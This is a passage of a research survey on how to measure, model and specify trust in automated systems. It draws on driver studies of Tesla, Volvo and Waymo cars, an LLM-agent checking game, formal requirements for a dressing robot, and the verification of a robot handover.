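*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) points out that people can judge the same system differently depending on their experience with it, their own characteristics and the situation. People who readily trust others also tend to agree with questionnaire statements whatever the subject, which inflates some scores for reasons unrelated to the car. Starting trust is also hard to predict from personality. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports four studies of Jian and colleagues' questionnaire, in which trust in a particular AI system was usually associated with a general tendency to trust machines, but mostly not with a tendency to trust people. Mayer and colleagues' propensity to trust, an obvious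 candidate for the prior probability in a formal model, may therefore need replacing with a propensity to trust machines specifically.

Trust also changes differently from person to person. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images with advice from an automated aid and rated their trust after each of 40 attempts. Their ratings showed an outcome bias, in which people judge the advice by how the attempt turned out, and a contrast effect, in which they compare the aid's performance with their own. Two people who see the aid make the same mistake can therefore adjust their trust by different amounts if only one of them got the answer right.

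A car can learn about its driver from the driver's behaviour. Suppose the planner starts with a prior equivalent to having seen two takeovers at eight trucks, a rate of 25%. After 20 more trucks, its estimate is 3/28, or about 11%, for Nadia and 10/28, or about 36%, for Tom. Both estimates are now much closer to the true rates. But most people do not meet 20 stopped trucks in a week, and Tom's trust may have changed by the time the car has estimated it.

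### Asking again

Researchers have to measure trust repeatedly to model how it changes, and the measuring may affect the result. Answering 12 questions after each of 40 events means 480 answers. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* warns that so many questions interrupt the person and may influence how they deal with the AI. Malle and Ullman worry that people start to answer mindlessly. The questions might also cause distrust, since a passenger who is asked at every junction whether the car's actions "will have a harmful or injurious outcome" might reasonably start to worry that they will.

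Shorter questionnaires help, such as Malle and Ullman's 10-item form of the MDMT. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reduces Jian and colleagues' 12 statements to three, about being confident in the AI, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In tests with written scenarios, the three-item score predicted people's intention to use an AI assistant about as well as the full questionnaire did. The score also fell when the assistant behaved unfairly, although none of the three items mentions integrity, so people may form one general impression that affects all their answers. However, these tests measured people's stated intentions, not their behavior.

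Asking fewer questions reduces the disturbance but does not show how large it was. A researcher could measure it by having half the participants rate their trust after every event and the other half only at the end, then comparing the two groups' takeovers and final ratings. Without such a check, a planner trained on the data might describe how drivers behave when they are repeatedly asked to rate their trust, which rarely happens in ordinary driving.

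### What a behavioural measure would need

Behaviour can be recorded without questions, but it has to be behaviour that reflects trust. Yujiao Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, published in June, proposes four criteria for this and applies them to language models. The behaviour should be:

- **history-dependent**, so that it changes with the partner's record;
- **partner-specific**, so that it can differ between one partner and another;
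- **costly**, so that a wrong decision to trust loses something;
- **separable from competence**, so that a person who simply knows the answer does not appear to trust.

Chen measures trust as a reduction in checking. In a game with four agents, each agent can solve one part of a password and sees only who has endorsed an answer to the other parts. An agent can pay a coin to check another part. The game eliminates any agent that submits a wrong password, or a random agent if nobody submits a password. Three of the agents run the same language model, and the fourth, D, follows a script that makes it reliable or unreliable. To separate trust from ordinary caution, Chen compares each model with the same model without memory of earlier games.

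Four of the six models checked roughly 60–85% less once they had a record of reliable play to go on. But most of the reduction had little to do with D. Multiplying Chen's figures for the number of checks by the share aimed at D gives the following averages per game:

| Model | All checks: no memory → reliable D | Checks on D: no memory → reliable D |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 → 1.33 | 1.18 → 0.16 |
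| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 → 2.20 | 1.25 → 0.53 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 → 0.63 | 0.08 → 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 → 1.15 | 0.28 → 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 → 5.69 | 1.58 → 1.38 |

GPT-5.1 made 2.38 fewer checks per game, and only about 0.14 of that reduction came from checks on D. The total therefore mostly measures trust in the team and does not meet the partner-specific criterion. The share of checks aimed at D meets it better. After D failed once, in the first game, that share was 48% for GPT-5.1 and 7% for the version without memory. For the two Claude models, the share hardly differed with and without memory.

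The spacing of D's failures mattered as well. When D failed in two consecutive games, 57% of Claude Sonnet's checks went to D in the games where D was right. When the two failures were further apart, the share was 24%, even though the second failure was more recent. A planner that only counts failures would miss this difference. It would be worth testing whether people respond the same way.

All four criteria make sense for people, but the comparison with a version that has no memory does not carry over. Suppose a warehouse worker ships parcels packed by a robot and can open any parcel to check it. Over a morning with a reliable robot, the worker's checks fall from 10 an hour to 4, though some of that drop may be due to boredom. A researcher could compare this with a morning in which the worker keeps getting unfamiliar robots. If checks then fall only from 10 to 8, the first robot's record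 explains about 4 of the original drop of 6. This comparison is imperfect because a good experience with one robot may lead the worker to check unfamiliar ones less too, and the measure would then understate the effect of experience.

Charging workers for each check could also turn trust into a probability. If a check costs the worker 10 pence and a missed faulty parcel costs them £1, a worker who cares only about money will check whenever they think the chance of a fault is above 10%. A researcher can vary the price of a check to find the point at which the worker stops checking.

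Cautious people will pay more than this, so the experiment should also include parcels with a *stated* fault rate. If the worker stops paying at 20 pence both for the robot's parcels and for parcels with a stated fault rate of 10%, the worker is treating the robot as if it failed 10% of the time. That figure is on the same scale as the robot's actual fault rate, so an engineer could use it in a calibration requirement.

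This would be harder to do with cars. A researcher cannot let people risk their safety in an unreliable car, and people may not behave the same way when they could lose a small sum of money as when they could crash. An experienced driver may also see that the road is clear without relying on the car, so the measure would not separate trust from the driver's own competence.

This kind of measure also covers only trust in the system's performance. Chen makes no claim about what the models believe, and defines trust as what an agent does at its own expense. If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, checking is only evidence of trust. The warehouse worker might stop opening parcels because the robot packs them perfectly, while suspecting that the company is using the robot to time every break. The record of checks would look like complete trust, and the researcher would learn of the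 suspicion only by asking the worker.

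## Observation of deployed systems: reliance on automated cars

Drivers of partly automated cars also decide how much to check on the car, and crash investigators and in-car cameras have recorded what drivers do. Researchers who want to formalise trust often point to fatal Tesla crashes, as Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska did in 2016. These records can show that someone relied on a car for something it could not do, but it is harder to tell from them what the person believed.

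### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling along a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it. The impact tore off the car's roof, and the driver died. Tesla's Autopilot was controlling the speed and steering. Autopilot is a *Level 2* system, which means it can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over.

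The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the trip from the car's data in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It displayed seven messages telling the driver to hold the wheel and sounded a chime six times. The driver's last recorded action, about 2.3 miles before the collision, was to set the cruise speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. Neither Autopilot nor the driver braked, although the NTSB found that the driver could have seen the truck in time to act.

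The owner's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. It also said that Autopilot's steering was for highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps. The car enforced neither rule. At this speed, it could wait up to five minutes before first reminding the driver to hold the wheel. It would also have allowed 90 mph on this road, where traffic could cross.

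Autopilot handled some hazards much better than others. After the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tested a Model S, which avoided most collisions with a vehicle ahead but did not respond effectively to vehicles crossing its path. Other makers' systems had the same limitation, and NHTSA (2017) closed its investigation without finding a defect. On the driver's last trip, Autopilot had detected a vehicle ahead seven times. If it handled these well, the driver was gaining evidence of an ability that would not help with a crossing truck.

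The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for so long. The evidence for over-reliance is strong, because the driver relied on the car to handle a hazard it could not detect, but the evidence for overtrust is weaker, because the NTSB could not determine why he was inattentive. It concluded that he either did not know of the manual's guidance or did not heed it.

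This difference matters for a formal model. If the driver thought Autopilot would brake for a crossing truck, the driver had a false belief about the car. If the driver knew it wouldn't but considered such a truck unlikely, the driver may have judged the car correctly and accepted the risk. The car's data would look the same in both cases. The driver's eight speeding violations in about five years make the second explanation plausible but don't establish it.

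### The recall and its results

NHTSA began another Autopilot investigation in August 2021. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot, just over two million cars in the United States. In its filing, which NHTSA quotes, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. According to the trade site Teslarati, the update included measures for drivers who used automatic steering outside controlled-access highways, and eventually suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to supervise the car. The update therefore still allowed Autopilot on roads where the NTSB had wanted the software to block it.

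NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024 (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). It had found that Tesla's method of keeping drivers attentive left a "critical safety gap", The Washington Times (2024) reported. NHTSA immediately opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that updated cars had already been in at least 20 crashes, and that testers who covered the cabin camera found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update. The test is more useful evidence than the crash count, because twenty crashes among two million cars could mean that the update failed or that it prevented many others. Determining which would require knowing how far people drove with Autopilot on.

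By 28 January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent rate for a recall, but it does not measure whether drivers are attentive. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the remedy was adequate.

### A month with the system

Field studies can follow drivers before anything goes wrong. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders to hold the wheel. If a driver ignored the first, silent reminder, the car added sounds and eventually slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

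Between the first and fourth weeks, drivers learned how long they could ignore the road. The rate of reminders that ended at the silent stage rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. In the ten seconds before and after silent reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points.

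These results show a problem with behavioural requirements. Suppose an engineer had required that "with probability at least 0.99, the driver responds before the reminder escalates." Drivers did so for 793 of 831 warnings in the first week (95.4%) and 1,104 of 1,113 in the fourth (99.2%). They would have missed the requirement in the first week and met it in the fourth, when they were paying less attention.

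The study is small, and 12 of its 16 lockouts came from one person. The researchers analysed hands and glances only around the reminders, so their figures don't describe whole journeys. In about half of the silent reminders with clear enough video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. This calls for some caution about the 25 seconds at Williston too, although the NTSB reports that the weight of a driver's hands was enough to register in that car.

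Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, studied 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, received two software updates during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by software version. Cameras recorded how often drivers used a phone or the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or handled objects. The table compares the first two weeks with the last two.

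| Group | Distracted with Pilot Assist | Distracted when driving manually | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (10 drivers) | 5.7% → 18.8% | 12.1% → 16.8% | 1.6 → 1.0 |
| **B** (10 drivers) | 7.4% → 24.7% | 12.8% → 9.6% | 2.4 → 0.6 |
| **C** (9 drivers) | 31.8% → 33.7% | 15.2% → 18.7% | 18.0 → 7.9 |

Groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, and then became less careful. But group B's second fortnight includes only about 36 minutes of driving with the system, 9 of them distracted, so a few long distractions, such as snacks, could account for much of the increase in distraction. As drivers gained experience, hands-off driving with Pilot Assist changed by different amounts in each group. It rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time in group A and from 1.5% to 2.0% in group C, and practically never happened in group B.

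Group C, for which there is much more data, was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Its training emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups' training emphasised the system's limits. This might explain part of the difference, but group C also had newer software and did more highway driving, and the study can't separate the effects of these factors.

All such comparisons are difficult because drivers choose when to switch the automation on. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) therefore told commuters not to use it on one day a week. Over six to eight weeks, system warnings became more frequent, as in the Tesla study, but listening to the radio was the only distraction more common with automation than on the control days. Drivers also preferred manual control when the road was demanding, so a study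 that simply compares driving with and without automation may be comparing easy roads with hard ones. Whether automation increases distraction isn't settled, since Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, again found that drivers tend to shift their attention away from driving when a Level 2 system is on.

Most of these studies observed behaviour without measuring trust, but the project that included Cooper and colleagues' study also surveyed its 30 drivers about trust. They became more willing to give up control, but their trust did not appear to influence how attentive they said they were or whether they intended to use the system, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023). *Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived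 safety, and trust*, a survey of experienced Level 2 users, found that people with more trust did more things unrelated to driving. A sample of 30 is probably too small to detect a correlation much below 0.5, so the two results are compatible with a moderate link between trust and attention. Both studies rely partly on what drivers say about their own attention.

### Driverless cars and public opinion

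Waymo's robotaxis have no one in the driver's seat, so a passenger cannot show distrust by taking the wheel. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports these figures alongside California's decision on 11 November to bar the cars from freeways.

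On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to changes that did not solve the problem. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

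The safety record and the ban can both be justified, because an average over millions of miles is weak evidence of how a car performs in a rare situation. In a made-up example, a car handles 99.99% of ordinary stretches of road correctly but only 60% of construction closures, and one stretch in 10,000 contains a closure. Its overall success rate is 99.986%. A passenger who expects 99.99% everywhere is almost exactly right on average but overestimates the car's success rate at closures by about 40 percentage points. Waymo's average may also reflect city streets more than freeways, since the company began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025.

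Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher and a co-author of the Tesla and Volvo studies above, gave Sataua another reason for caution. Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so some of those miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. This is a good reason not to treat 82% as a constant, but the reduction is so large that moderate changes would probably still leave the cars much safer than human drivers on the roads where they already operate.

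The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) examined national surveys of US drivers from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, drivers came to trust Level 2 systems more and to consider them safer, though these systems still need a watchful driver. Drivers also became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways, but less comfortable with fully automated private cars and robotaxis, even though Waymo reports far fewer injuries for its robotaxi service.

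This doesn't prove the public is badly calibrated. The survey asked about robotaxis in general, and a person can believe that a robotaxi crashes less often than a human driver and still be uncomfortable in one. Reimer thinks people expect robots to be better than humans, and that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand. Someone with that standard could know Waymo's record and still choose not to ride.

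Ridership is no better as a measure of national opinion. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets, but its passengers chose to ride and may trust the cars more than most people do. Driverless freeway rides fell to zero in November because a regulator and the company stopped them. A model that inferred trust from freeway use would have shown a complete loss of trust, even if no passenger had changed their mind.

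### Operating limits and the driver's knowledge of them

After Williston, the NTSB recommended that Level 2 systems work only in the conditions for which their makers designed them, known as the *operational design domain*. For Autopilot, an engineer could write this as

always (Autopilot is on → the road is limited-access).

One can check this against the car's software and map data without measuring anyone's trust. Writing it down also requires deciding exactly which roads qualify, which the manual left unclear. Christopher Hart, a member of the board, noted that the manual allowed Autopilot on "highways" and that the road at Williston was arguably one. He also doubted that many owners read the manual.

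A separate clause must require that the driver knows the car's limits. The calibration requirement |*b* − *p*| ≤ 0.05 can express this for a single hazard, such as crossing trucks. If a car almost never brakes for them, *p* is close to 0, and the driver's *b* must be no more than about 0.05, even if the driver rightly trusts the car to follow traffic. Researchers can't infer *b* from a log of steering inputs, so they have to ask drivers what they expect the car to do.

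Owning a car with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance doesn't seem to teach people what these systems can and can't do. DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) surveyed 102 owners and 262 non-owners, and the owners knew no more about them than the non-owners did. One possible reason is that an owner may drive for years without meeting a hazard that the system can't handle. Drivers can be wrong about everyday functions too. Most believe that their system lets them make small steering adjustments without switching it off, whether or not it does, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*.

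If the software enforces a limit, it matters less whether the driver knows it, provided the car can recognise when it has reached that limit. A car can use maps to identify the kind of road it is on, but glare or dirt on a camera is harder to detect. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded an investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, after reviewing crashes in poor visibility. The system had either failed to detect that its cameras were impaired or warned the driver too late to react. A rule such as "always, if the cameras are impaired, the driver is in control" would help in these cars only if the specification also required them to detect the impairment and give the driver a minimum number of seconds to respond.

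Software updates complicate both clauses because an update can change *p* overnight, while *b* still reflects months of driving with the old version. The specification therefore has to name the software version for which *p* holds and require the car to tell the driver when an update changes what the car can handle.

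## Engineering case studies: specifying trustworthy behaviour instead

An engineer can check that Autopilot runs only on limited-access roads without knowing what any driver thinks of it. Some engineers would handle trust the same way. They would find out what people need before they can reasonably trust a system, turn those needs into requirements on the system's behaviour, and verify those requirements without including anyone's state of mind in the formula.

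There are good reasons to specify behaviour instead of trust. Purely behavioural requirements don't reward a robot for seeming better than it is or for dropping a bottle on purpose. Proving that the robot meets them doesn't depend on a model of trust fitted to a few dozen strangers. The requirements also protect people who have no opinion of the system, such as a pedestrian who hasn't seen an autonomous car coming.

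### Finding out what people need

The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme of UK Research and Innovation, a British public funder, was one large effort to work out such requirements. A workshop it held in September 2021 led to the roadmap *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, which describes specification for autonomous systems as still more a craft than a science. As an example of the problem, Moreau and Mousavi (2024) point out in *Trustworthiness by design* that developers of machine-learning software often specify a measure to optimise, such as efficiency, instead of the qualities that the people affected need.

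In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) sorted the qualities discussed in the literature into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ethics and "regulatability", which covers how easily others can verify and understand the system. They deliberately left out users' trust. The list is a useful checklist for engineers, but it doesn't specify how much of each quality a particular robot needs, and Chance and colleagues note that the qualities can conflict.

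*Trust Me?* (McGarry, 2021) describes such a conflict from another workshop in the programme, where one of the 22 experts was building software that shows people what their friends recommend. Naming the friend who recommended a doctor makes the advice easier to trust, but may also reveal that the friend is a patient. The experts concluded that the requirements for trust depend on how a system is used and whom it affects. Sixteen of them worked at universities, however, so the workshop is mainly evidence of what experts think people need.

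Engineers have little evidence on how best to ask people directly, although doing so seems an obvious improvement. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) cites a review that found 30 practices for developing requirements on explanations, most of which nobody had evaluated in a real project. It also cites a comparison in which interviews were more efficient than focus groups or surveys.

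### A robot that helps people dress

*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) shows how concerns about a dressing robot are turned into formulas. It starts from an earlier team's hazard analysis of the robot. That team looked for mistakes the person could make at each stage of the task. For the robot, they used five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. An analyst applying these words to a stop signal, for example, would ask what would happen if the signal never came, came when it shouldn't, came too early or too late, or had the wrong content. The hazards led to 146 requirements in ordinary English.

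One hazard was that the person gets in the way of the robot's arm. The analysts recommended tracking the person's position, warning them at a set boundary "and/or" providing an emergency stop. Because of the "or", a robot that only gave warnings would arguably comply. Chakraborty and colleagues split the recommendation into separate requirements for pausing, warning and stopping, and wrote the first as

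*When potentialCollisionDetected Robot shall immediately satisfy trajectoryPaused & userReminderIssued.*

This is a sentence in FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which NASA developed. It reads like stilted English, but each part fills a fixed field, here the condition, the component, the timing and the response, so the software can translate it into temporal logic automatically. A hazard from another stage of dressing needed exactly the same sentence. After many such splits and mergers, the 146 requirements became 117 different FRET sentences.

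The fixed fields also force people to replace vague words. In one requirement, "timely" became "within 30 seconds", and in another, "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. FRET can show that a number is missing, but someone still has to choose it, for example by deciding how long a person can safely wait partly dressed. Here, an expert on the dressing robot chose the numbers from experience in the laboratory. Working out what the 146 sentences meant took ten weeks in total, including only about ten hours of discussion with this expert.

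A FRET sentence can still mean something its writers did not intend. Consider the requirement that the robot stop moving when it loses track of the person:

*Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped.*

FRET translates this into

[always ((¬lost ∧ next lost) → next stopped)] ∧ (lost → stopped).

The first part covers every moment after the start at which the robot loses track of the person, and the second covers a robot that starts without tracking them. In both cases the arm must be still at that moment, but the formula doesn't restrict what happens next. A robot could stop for one time step and then move again while still not tracking the person. Another requirement might rule this out, but replacing "Upon" with "Whenever" would do so directly, since the arm would then have to be still at every moment when the robot is not tracking the person.

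The collision requirement has a subtler problem. Pausing for a *detected* collision is easy for a robot that detects nothing, so a separate requirement says that the robot must detect potential collisions with probability at least 0.9. FRET translates this one into

P≥1 [always (potential collision → P≥0.9 [collision detected])].

Under the standard semantics of this logic, P≥0.9 [φ] is true in a state if the possible futures on which φ holds have a total probability of at least 0.9. But the present state already settles whether the robot has detected the collision, so this is true on all futures or none. The 0.9 therefore has no effect, and the formula requires the robot to detect every potential collision immediately. A robot that detects 95% of them would satisfy the intended requirement but fail the printed one. The 0.9 would have an effect if the formula referred to the next moment instead,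 as in P≥0.9 [next collision detected].

Chakraborty and colleagues then used FRET to check whether the requirements were *realisable*, meaning that some robot could satisfy all of them at once. They found a conflict when a spoken command is both incomplete and ambiguous. One requirement has the robot confirm an ambiguous command immediately, while another has it use several channels of communication before confirming an incomplete one. They propose that the robot use several channels before confirming ambiguous commands too.

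The repair removes the conflict between these sentences but weakens the requirement. FRET's translation of "A before B" is satisfied if B never happens, so a robot that never confirms an ambiguous command would comply. For the same reason, a robot that never finishes dressing anyone satisfies the requirement to dress them correctly before the task is complete. Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the check after the change but do not report the result.

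They checked each category of requirement separately, so a conflict between a safety requirement and a communication requirement, for example, could have gone unnoticed. In four of the six categories, the checker also found that the requirements left out assumptions about the robot's starting state. They did not check in this study whether the robot satisfies the requirements.

The requirements also came from analysing what could go wrong, not from asking people what would make them trust the robot. The two overlap a good deal, since few people trust a robot that might hit them. But a person who needs help dressing might care as much about who can see the camera images, or about being left half-dressed while the robot recalculates, and a hazard analysis could easily miss both. *Verifiably Safe and Trusted Human-AI Systems* (2023), a research agenda, calls for formal methods that start from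 users' real-life understanding of trust. The dressing study provides most of the technical method for this, but some of the requirements would have to come from interviews with the people being dressed.

### Requirements for explanations

Explanations are one thing people plausibly need from a robot. Moreau and Mousavi argue that engineers should specify explanations from the outset. They use automated loan decisions to show that different people need them for different purposes. An explanation helps a rejected applicant see what to correct and helps the lender show that it followed the rules.

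*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for robots that can explain themselves. Its example is a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. A program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans makes the rover's main decisions and receives all the information that the rest of the rover produces. Suppose the rover abandons its route to waypoint B and goes to waypoint C. If the operator asks why, the program can look up the belief and the rule that triggered the change: the rover's sensors indicated an obstacle on the way to B, and the rover must not hit obstacles.

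This has an advantage over an explanation that a language model writes afterwards, because the record contains what caused the decision. An explanation based on the record can still be wrong about the world, for example if the rover recorded an obstacle that was not there. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that the rover also show the operator an image of what it saw, so that the operator can judge its belief as well as its reasoning. Their example of a property that a model checker could verify has the same limitation, because it requires the rover eventually to *believe* that it has reached its goal, and a lost rover could believe this wrongly.

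The rover can also answer questions about actions it has not taken. An inspector might ask why it can't go to a waypoint that is too close to a waste drum. The rover tries the instruction internally without moving, finds that a rule blocks it, and reports the rule. A model checker could cover every waypoint at once, but an inspector who isn't a logician may learn more from asking about a few dangerous ones.

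This is a proposed design, and the rover is a worked example on paper. In earlier work, the same group had presented scenarios from nuclear sites to 16 people with a stake in such systems and asked what they would want to know. Taylor later led a 2025 nuclear case study on eliciting explainability requirements, which Chakraborty and colleagues cite alongside later work that wrote some explainability requirements in FRET. For the rover, one might write

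*Upon operator_asks_why Rover shall within 5 seconds satisfy cause_stated.*

The timing is easy to verify. Most of the difficulty is in "cause_stated", because what counts as stating the cause depends on who is asking. An operator in an emergency may need four words, while an investigator a week later may want the sensor log.

*When Robots Say No* (2025) provides some evidence that explanations affect trust. In its experiment, a robot declined to help a person, with or without an explanation. Trust initially fell by a similar amount in both cases, but recovered better over time if the robot had explained. A requirement to explain refusals could therefore be worth having even if it doesn't reduce the initial loss of trust. The specification would also have to require that the explanation is true.

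### Proof, simulation and a real robot

Even when a set of requirements is consistent, engineers still have to check whether a robot meets them. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) does this for a humanoid robot that hands a person an object while the two assemble a table. The robot lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers considered a success rate of 95% acceptable for a factory and 60% acceptable for research.

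The first estimates of the robot's handover success rate were almost 100% from a probabilistic model checker, 80% from a simulation that ran the robot's real control software, and 88% from 100 handovers to 10 volunteers.

The researchers then looked for the causes of the disagreement. In the simulation, the robot dropped the object in 20% of attempts, mostly because of placeholder values for physical properties such as inertia. The real robot dropped it 2 or 3 times in 100. But the formal model had left out drops altogether, so the simulation was right that they happen and wrong about how often. The formal model had a second fault, which took several steps to repair:

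| Version of the formal model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Guessed sensor error rates | almost 100% |
| Error rates from the physical tests | almost 100% |
| One reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
| Drops added | 88.2% |
| Software crashes added | 88.0% |

Better data made no difference at first because the model repeated failed sensor readings until the robot timed out after 100 seconds. A sensor that fails 7% of the time will almost always succeed eventually if it has hundreds of attempts. The model checker calculated correctly, but the model wrongly used 7% as the error rate of a single reading, when it was the share of whole handovers in which the pressure sensor failed.

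After similar corrections, the simulation gave 87.8%. Webster and colleagues conclude that the three methods agree on 87.9%, plus or minus 0.1%. This is much less impressive than it sounds. The final result of the formal model is simply the chance that nothing goes wrong:

0.998 (no crash) × 0.98 (no drop) × 0.929 (pressure sensed) × 0.969 (hand located) = 0.880.

Three of these four figures come from the physical tests, so the model's results could hardly have differed from the test results. The researchers had also adjusted the simulation to match the tests. The "0.1%" measures only how closely the methods agree. The robot's true success rate is much less certain, mainly because there were only 100 physical handovers. If the handovers are treated as independent, 88 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 94%, so the robot probably fails the factory requirement.

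The greater benefit of combining the methods was that they revealed different faults.

Simulation exposed the drops before anyone had tested the real robot with people. It also showed that the control software crashed once in 500 simulated handovers, when the program that plans the arm's movements didn't respond in time. The 100 physical tests missed this crash, as 100 tests would about 82% of the time at that rate.

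Physical tests showed that some people pull too gently for the pressure sensor to detect, and that the tracking system sometimes loses the object. People's hands also came within 10 cm of the robot's, which never happened in the simulation, so the simulation could not test the speed limit that applies at that distance. The robot sometimes broke a separate speed limit for starting up in both the simulation and the physical tests. The formal model could not have revealed this because it contained no speeds.

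Model checking does not seem to have found any fault in the robot that the other methods missed. Its advantage was that the researchers could change an assumption and recalculate the success rate over every possible run in at most 90 seconds, slightly longer than a single simulated handover took. This would have been more valuable if they had used it to model people who behave differently from the volunteers, most of whom were roboticists and all of whom had practised until they succeeded three times in a row.

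None of the three methods adequately tested the important requirement that the robot must not let go if the person isn't ready. In the physical tests, every person was ready every time. The simulation recorded 53 cases in which the person wasn't ready, and the robot kept hold of the object in all of them. But these match the simulation's 53 sensor errors (32 for pressure and 21 for location), in which the person was ready and the sensors failed to detect it. The formal model gave a probability of 1 that the robot meets the requirement, but it assumed that the person stays ready and that the sensors never report readiness by mistake. The second assumption came from the physical tests, which couldn't have revealed such a mistake because nobody was ever unready.

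Neither the simulation nor the proof tested the case where the person is not ready. The robot may well be safe in this respect, but an engineer who saw "100%" from the simulation and "probability 1" from the proof would reasonably believe that both methods had confirmed it.

### The right specification, in words people can read

Even with a perfect model, the specification may not match what the person wanted. Quartey (2026) gives an example in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on verifiable robots. A robot asked to "bring the red book on the table to the sofa" might translate the request as "eventually, the book is on the sofa". If the person also wanted the robot to stay out of part of the room, a plan verified against that specification could still take it through the forbidden area.

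Quartey addresses this with LIMP, a system that translates a spoken or written request into explicit constraints and a map of the objects involved, which the person can inspect. Other methods in the dissertation deal with later errors. One updates the robot's map of the scene after the robot moves something, because the map it planned with is then out of date. Another trains skills that predict their own effects, such as "the robot is holding the book", so that the robot can monitor its progress and replan if something goes wrong.

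Inspecting a translation helps only people who can understand it. The dressing formulas above take some effort to read, and their faults are easy to miss. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) addresses this problem. Over five weeks, Hickey directed a group of AI agents that produced a compiler, other software and a processor design, along with mathematical proofs about them. A small program checked every proof, and no person reviewed any. Hickey focused instead on the *statements* being proved, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless.

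The agents also write certificates, which restate in simpler terms what they have proved. The program checks that each certificate follows from the original statement. Suppose the agents have proved that a robot arm stops within 0.2 seconds if the brake works. They could write a certificate stating that the arm stops within half a second if the brake works. If they left out the condition about the brake, the program would reject the certificate because it would no longer follow from what they had proved.

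This guards against overtrust, because a reader who understands the certificate correctly cannot believe more than the proof establishes. The certificate may still tell them much less than the proof does, since "the arm either stops or doesn't" also follows from the original statement, so someone has to judge whether a certificate is worth reading.

Hickey also tries to get the specification right before the work starts. A person describes the objective in prose. The system then looks for gaps and inconsistencies and interviews the person about them, and the revised prose becomes the source for the formal specification. Success criteria are fixed at the same stage, so nobody can adjust them later to suit the result. A team designing a dressing robot could interview its future users in much the same way.

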